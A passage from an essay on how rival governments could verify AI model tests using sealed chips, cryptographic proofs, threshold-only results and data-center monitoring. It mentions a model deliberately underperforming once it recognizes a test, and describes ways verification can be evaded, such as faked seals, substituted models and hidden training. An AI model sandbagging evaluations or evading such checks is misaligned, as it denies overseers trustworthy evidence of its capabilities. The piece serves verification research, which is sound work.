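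The 2026 pilot is the best evidence that two organizations can protect real secrets from each other in a test. But Flash-Lite is a small model that Google already offered to customers, and the sealed chips were in Google's cloud. A Chinese tester would be much less willing than Singapore's to trust chips that belonged to the company being tested.

Sealed computing is already a commercial product. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models this way, and NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, has a project with OpenMined on confidential testing. The technology is still difficult to use at large scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) judged it better suited to checks on a single graphics chip than to a full frontier training run, which uses hundreds or thousands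 of chips.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A company can also prove mathematically that a committed model produced a certain output, without revealing the model or requiring the verifier to trust the chip's maker. The company's computer turns the model's calculation into a very long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then sends random challenges. One widely used method checks a sum of about a billion terms in 30 rounds, halving the problem each time. A prover who has falsified the sum will almost certainly fail.

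The drawback is that proofs take a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) cites a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 questions of that length would take about 22 hours on one graphics chip. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, around a thousand times as long as the step itself. But proving times are falling quickly. The paper also lists a commercial system that proves 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, which would handle the same 100 questions in just over an hour.

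Some of the faster proofs are unsuitable for rivals. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to a whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof for the same seven-billion-parameter model takes 388 seconds. The method saves time by revealing randomly chosen parts of the calculation, including some of the model's weights, for the verifier to check. A customer who suspects a company of substituting a cheaper model might accept this, but an American company wouldn't want to show its weights to Beijing.

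*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also adapts these proofs to a model's test scores. A developer commits to a model, an auditor then chooses the questions, and the developer proves that the score lies within an agreed range. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't tune the model to the questions. The main calculations for a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and the auditor needed less than half a second to check the proof. The method hides the weights, but the auditor sees the score and the model's basic design. The developer sees the questions, so the method can't be used for questions based on secret knowledge of weapons.

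Liang works at Peking University and Xia at Shenzhen University, so China has its own experts in this field. A joint project would give away less than most technical cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues similarly judge verification to be one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on.

### One secret model, one threshold

Suppose Washington wants to show Beijing that an unreleased American model is still a poor hacker. The two governments have agreed that a model becomes dangerous when it can solve 20 out of 100 hard hacking problems. The company won't reveal the model or its score, and the Chinese testers won't reveal their problems. Sealed hardware could handle this in four steps:

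1. Both sides read and approve a program that gives the model the problems, marks its answers and compares the score with 20.
2. The company commits to the model and the testers commit to their problems, so that neither side can make changes to suit what the other has brought.
3. A sealed computer proves that it is running the approved program. Each side uploads its encrypted files, and the computer checks them against the commitments.
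4. The model solves 14 problems. The computer signs the words "below 20" and erases everything else.

The Chinese testers could also load their best elicitation tools and test the model as hard as they could, because the Americans would never see the tools. This is the largest advantage of a sealed test over comparing methods in talks.

The Americans would worry that the hidden problems had another purpose. A dishonest tester might submit 100 versions of one question, such as whether the model knows a certain secret, and the verdict would reveal the answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests limiting the output to a pass or fail and having the program block any attempt to read the weights. The Americans could also ask to open ten of the problems, chosen at random. If half the set were improper, the chance of drawing ten proper ones would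 be less than 0.1%. The testers could not use those ten problems in future, so they would have to write spares.

"Below 20" is also a narrower claim than "safe". The model may have recognized the test and done badly on purpose, or the testers may have been poor at drawing out what it can do. Rare failures are almost impossible to rule out. If a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests will find nothing 99% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows more generally that when harm is rare enough, a clean result from a test of any practical size is not good evidence of safety.

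### What a yes or no gives away

Beijing learns something even from the answer "below 20", which rules out 81 of the 101 possible scores. The test is meant to reveal that much, and Washington has agreed to it.

Further questions could reveal the model's exact score. If the testers could ask about a new threshold each time, they would start with 50, then try 25 or 75, and keep halving the range. Seven answers would be enough, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 possibilities. Once the testers knew that the model was one point below a threshold, they could swap in a single new problem and find out whether the model could solve it.

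Repeated tests would reveal the pace of American progress, just as regular updates in the talks would. If American models pass in March, June and September but fail in December, Beijing will know roughly when they became dangerous. A government that expects its model to fail might skip the December test, but skipping it would reveal almost as much.

The two governments could limit the number of answers by agreeing beforehand on one test, one threshold and one answer for each model. If testing were compulsory for every model above a certain size, submitting a model would reveal only that it existed and was above that size. But any change to the agreement could also reveal information. For example, a sudden American request to raise the threshold from 20 to 30 would suggest that a model had just scored in the twenties.

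The box can also reveal a model's size, because larger models usually take longer to answer. The program should therefore release every result at a fixed time, whether the model took three hours or nine. The size of a mathematical proof can reveal the same information, because a bigger model can produce a bigger proof. *NanoZK* (2026) addresses this with proofs of 3.2 to 3.7 kilobytes for each part of a model, whatever its dimensions.

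### Who builds the box?

A sealed test is only as trustworthy as the chip it runs on, and the United States and China have no chip that both trust. Beijing would suspect Nvidia of leaving a way in for American intelligence, and Washington would suspect Huawei of leaving one for Chinese intelligence. In the neutron experiment's protocol, the inspector picks some detectors for the inspection and takes others home to examine. Each detector is a tube of gel, which is simple enough to check this way. A modern processor has billions of transistors, and an expert could examine one for months without finding a hidden flaw.

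Known flaws already let attackers defeat this kind of seal. In 2025 researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which they placed a small device between a processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from sealed areas on Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker with those keys could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's chips and run AI programs without it. A cheat could then make an unsealed computer look sealed. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which most criminals can't get but a government hosting the machine in its own building would have.

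Schnabl and colleagues point out that if the same test were run on both American and Chinese chips, each side could believe whichever result it trusted, but the model and the questions would be exposed if either chip's security were broken.

Baker and colleagues instead propose splitting control between the two sides. The verifier supplies and operates the chips, so it can trust the result. The prover controls the room around them, so it can trust that only the agreed answer leaves. In the hacking example, Chinese technicians would bring their own computers to a building in the United States. American guards would search the technicians on the way out, and metal shielding would block radio signals. The computers would presumably have to stay there for good or be destroyed, since they would have held the model.

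This replaces a very hard problem in chip design with a familiar one in physical security, and it seems the most promising arrangement for two governments that distrust each other's hardware. It is still demanding, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls the trusted computing infrastructure needed to rerun AI work "a tall order". The guards would also need to know what they were letting out. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a prototype that signs and records each declared message leaving a sealed AI service. In a trial, the messages that arrived outside matched their declarations.

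### Models that nobody declares

All of these methods prove something only about the model that the company submits. An American company with a dangerous model could submit last year's harmless one, and the proof would still be valid. For a model already on the market, the verifier has a check similar to picking a random warhead from an active missile. Chinese testers could buy access as ordinary customers, save some of the answers and ask for proof that the committed model produced them. This check doesn't work for unreleased models, which worry governments most, because they have no customers.

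The alternative, proposed by Baker and colleagues, is for each side to declare its large data centers and what they are doing, and for the other to check that the declaration is true and complete. They count six largely independent ways of checking: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Using national intelligence means each government would rely partly on the spying that makes the other nervous about talks.

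*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a network tap that would take cryptographic fingerprints of all data entering or leaving a data center. The verifier would receive only the fingerprints. It would later pick some at random, and the company would have to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data against the company's declaration. If the company had misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, however large the data center was. Passive splitters in the optical fiber would let the company see every signal sent to the verifier, so the two sides wouldn't need a processor they both trusted.

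Nobody has built the device yet, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. Even with the device in place, a company could train a secret model inside the data center, but it would find it hard to get the results out unnoticed.

Power measurements could help detect the training itself. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses detailed recordings of the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew, including periods when training was hidden among ordinary requests. A real check would have to work across thousands of chips whose owner was trying to disguise the pattern.

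Smaller projects may escape these checks. Baker and colleagues consider only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves out consumer graphics chips. Such a system would still make it hard to train a frontier model in secret, but someone could run a stolen copy or fine-tune an open one for hacking on far less equipment. Baker and colleagues conclude that determined governments could probably get around the technical checks until much more research is done, but that whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner.

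The modest tools are therefore the most useful for the talks now planned. Officials could already use cryptographic commitments with free software. A sealed test of a small model could follow within months, and if the model were public, a fault in the seal would not expose either side's secrets. Proof that a country has no dangerous model at all is much further away.

These methods don't protect what the two sides reveal while negotiating. Before a sealed computer can report that a model's score is "below 20", negotiators have to agree on 20 as the threshold. If the Americans accept that figure at once but spend two days resisting 15, the Chinese delegates may conclude that an American model has scored between 15 and 20. The two governments can reduce this risk by setting the threshold before anyone has run the test, and by sending negotiators who haven't heard the results of similar tests.
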